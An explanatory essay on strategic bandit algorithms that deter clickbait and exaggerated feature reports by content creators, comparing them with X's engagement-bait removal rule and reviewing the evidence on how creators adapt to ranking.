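In *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023) study a game they call a *strategic click-bandit*, in which creators can use deceptive titles. Each of $K$ creators has an item whose average value to users who click on it is a fixed number $\mu$ between 0 and 1. The platform announces its algorithm, and each creator then chooses a click rate $s$, for instance by writing a more or less tempting title. The platform makes $T$ recommendations without knowing any $s$ or $\mu$ in advance, and each creator wants as many clicks as possible.

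In their running example, the platform's benefit from a recommendation is

$$u(s,\mu)=s\mu-\lambda(s-\mu)^2$$

The second term is a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for a title that attracts more or fewer clicks than the item deserves. The best click rate for the platform is $s^*(\mu)=\left(1+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)\mu$, which is $1.1\mu$ when $\lambda=5$. The platform therefore does best when titles are slightly more attractive than the items behind them.

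An ordinary algorithm invites clickbait even if it knows everything about the items. Suppose the best item has a value of 0.8, so its ideal click rate is 0.88. If the platform always recommends the item with the highest value, its creator can raise the click rate to 1 without losing a single recommendation. The platform's benefit drops from 0.672 to 0.600 every time. (The paper puts this loss at 0.1 or more, but its formula gives 0.072.)

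Ranking by $u$, which already includes a penalty for clickbait, helps only if the leader has close rivals. If the second-best item has a value of 0.7 and an ideal title, its benefit is 0.515, so the leader can still choose a click rate of 1 and win. If the rival's value is 0.78, its benefit is 0.639, and the leader has to keep its click rate to about 0.96 to win. Under a clickbait penalty like Seznam's, a publisher with much better articles than its rivals could likewise use more clickbait and still win.

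Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore add a threat. Their algorithm, *UCB-S*, works as follows:

1. Among the remaining creators, it recommends the one whose item has the highest *plausible* value, given the data so far.
2. It updates a range of plausible click rates and a range of plausible values for that creator. Each range extends $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$ on either side of the average, where $n$ is the number of impressions for the click rate and the number of clicks for the value.
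3. It calculates the ideal click rate for every plausible value. If the creator's plausible click rates all lie above or all lie below these ideal rates, it never recommends that creator again.
4. If it has dropped everyone, it chooses among all the creators at random.

A creator with an item worth 0.8 and a click rate of 1 would typically stay in the feed for about 6,600 of 50,000 recommendations. After that, the creator gets no more clicks if other creators remain. For a creator who chooses the ideal click rate, the chance of being removed by mistake is at most about $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the total number of recommendations.

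The main theorem covers every Nash equilibrium. The creators with the best items choose click rates that differ from the ideal by at most about a constant times $\sqrt{K\ln T/T}$. Creators with worse items may differ more from the ideal, because the algorithm recommends them less often and so collects less evidence against them. The platform's total loss grows no faster than about $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. At this rate, cutting the bound on the average loss to a tenth takes roughly 100 times as many recommendations.

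Kleine Buening and colleagues also simulated four creators with items worth between 0.675 and 0.75, who adjusted their click rates over 20 rounds of 50,000 recommendations. Under a standard algorithm, all four kept their click rates close to 1. UCB-S did worse at first because it dropped all four creators and chose at random, but the creators adapted and its losses fell well below those of the standard algorithm. The best creator's click rate ended up close to the ideal.

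The guarantee relies on assumptions that a news feed would not meet:

- Creators know the algorithm, choose one click rate at the start and keep it. Whether the method works against creators who keep adapting is an open question.
- The value of each item is fixed, so the model cannot show whether creators would invest in quality instead of bait.
- A creator who loses their place cannot come back under another name.
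- Creators can set their click rates freely. In practice, a good article on an obscure subject may get few clicks whatever its title, and UCB-S also drops creators whose click rates are too *low*.

The rule would also need a lot of data. Click rates in a feed are often a few per cent, and by the formula above, measuring a click rate to within a percentage point takes about 216,000 impressions. Tighter statistical bounds would reduce that number, but the rule still suits publishers or channels better than single articles.

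### When creators can misreport to every user

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, allow creators to change their behaviour at every recommendation. Each item now has a list of features, or *context*, that describes how well it suits the current user. Only the creator sees the true list $x^*$, and the platform sees the list $x$ that the creator reports. A video maker might add a popular topic tag to a video on another subject. The reward depends on the true features:

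$$r=\langle\theta^*,x^*\rangle+\text{noise}$$

The brackets denote the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in $\theta^*$. Standard algorithms fail here because every creator exaggerates, which makes all the items look equally good.

The remedy is a *grim trigger*, a game theory term for a threat to stop cooperating permanently after a violation. The platform compares the total reward it expected from a creator's reports with the total it received. If the platform knows $\theta^*$, it drops the creator when the expected total exceeds the actual total by more than $2\sqrt{n\ln T}$, where $n$ is the number of times it has recommended that creator. For $T=10{,}000$, this threshold allows an average exaggeration of about 0.19 after 1,000 recommendations and about 0.06 after 10,000.

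If the platform does not know $\theta^*$, it may never learn it, because false reports distort the estimates, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that it does not need to learn it. Their algorithm estimates the weights separately for each creator, so one creator's false reports cannot get another removed. It removes a creator if a cautious estimate of the rewards implied by their reports exceeds a generous estimate of the rewards received. The algorithm must estimate each implied reward at the time of the recommendation, because later estimates would fit the false reports to the rewards received and hide the exaggeration.

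Honest reporting is then close to an equilibrium, because no creator can gain much by lying. The bound on the platform's total loss across all equilibria is much weaker than in the earlier game. It grows as $dK^2\sqrt{KT}$, where $d$ is the number of features. Ignoring constants and taking $d=1$, the bound for the 450 publishers in Seznam's feed would become informative only after about 18 trillion recommendations. Kleine Buening and colleagues believe the factor $K^2$ is unnecessary, but they have not proved it.

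They also assume that creators never make their items look worse than they are. This assumption matters because, in an example they give, a creator who sometimes does this can appear to be the best choice every time while being the best only half the time.

In simulations with five creators, the standard algorithm did better than the grim trigger while all the creators were honest. After the creators had adapted for 20 rounds, the standard algorithm did almost as badly as choosing at random, while the grim trigger did about as well as at the start. A platform that compared the two on its current catalogue would have picked the wrong one. Creators still manipulated their features under the grim trigger, but it limited how much they gained.

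### Payments and removals on X

Payments give creators another reason to seek attention. Roytburg (2026), in *One of X’s most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned*, profiles a creator who made $80,000 from X, typically $3,000 to $10,000 a month. He estimates that about 20% of his posts are meant to be more provocative. One case can't show how common this is or how much he would have posted without the money.

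On July 16, 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would remove users from its revenue-sharing programme if they solicited engagement three or more times (Hutchinson, 2026, *X updates its engagement bait detection*). Bier gave the example "I'll follow everyone who replies". X uses the AI system Grok to find such posts and also refers the accounts to its policy team for suspension.

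Like UCB-S, X's rule is public and threatens creators with removal, but it judges them on different evidence. UCB-S compares clicks with what users get after clicking, so it could catch a new trick that nobody has described. X's rule covers direct requests for engagement, so a creator can avoid it by provoking replies without asking for them.

The fixed limit of three also treats prolific accounts more harshly. If Grok wrongly flagged one post in 1,000 and the count never reset, a creator who never solicited engagement would have about an 8% chance of removal after 1,000 posts and 58% after 3,000. UCB-S avoids this problem by using averages and requiring stronger evidence than chance errors would produce.

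X soon replaced the programme itself. Existing members could earn from it until September 7, according to *X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program* (Moon, 2026). *X replaces ‘misaligned’ revenue sharing program with Original Content Rewards* (Ammon News, 2026) lists conditions for the new programme, including 500 verified followers and 500,000 impressions from verified users in 90 days. Creators also have to contribute original material. Original material can be clickbait, and the impressions threshold still rewards attention.

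In the worked example from *Clickbait vs. Quality*, halving the payment creators receive for being shown would halve average quality when tricks are free, because creators would have less to compete for. Cutting everyone's pay is therefore a poor remedy. Paying creators when users report satisfaction in surveys would address clickbait more directly, though creators would then try to influence the answers.

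### Evidence on supply

Most field experiments on feeds measure how they affect readers. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review (Clementson, 2026), cites two. Changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election did not measurably alter several political attitudes over three months, but a later experiment on X found that its algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions. Clementson argues that both experiments leave out a second effect, in which people who post learn from the ranking what spreads, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone. The researcher Kevin Munger goes further on the blog *Never Met a Science*, arguing that the feedback producers get from their audiences is by far the largest effect of social media.

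These are arguments, and neither author measures how much a ranking change altered the supply of content. The theorems don't measure this either, since they show only what follows if creators behave as assumed. The evidence that creators adapt to algorithms comes mainly from what creators themselves report. X has said that it detected 1.5 million stolen posts in one cycle, but that count doesn't show whether people posted fewer of them afterwards.

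A platform could test the models with data it mostly has or could collect. It would have to sample from all uploads, because a feed can show less clickbait while creators produce as much as before. It would also need a measure of quality that tricks cannot raise directly, such as ratings from people who have read the whole article.

A study of how creators respond would have to follow the same creators over time. Suppose 40 of 100 creators post clickbait and 10 of those leave after a new penalty. The share posting clickbait falls from 40% to 33%, although none of the remaining creators has changed what they post. Departures and changes in posting call for different policies, especially if the creators who leave return under new names.

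A platform could test the prediction about tricks that take more effort by publishing its ranking metric in some regions and not in others. Quality should be higher where the metric is public, and the platform should check whether satisfaction is higher there too. It could test the click-bandit by announcing a removal rule in some regions and measuring the gap between each creator's click rate and readers' later ratings. The gap should narrow most among the creators with the best content, because they have the most exposure to lose.
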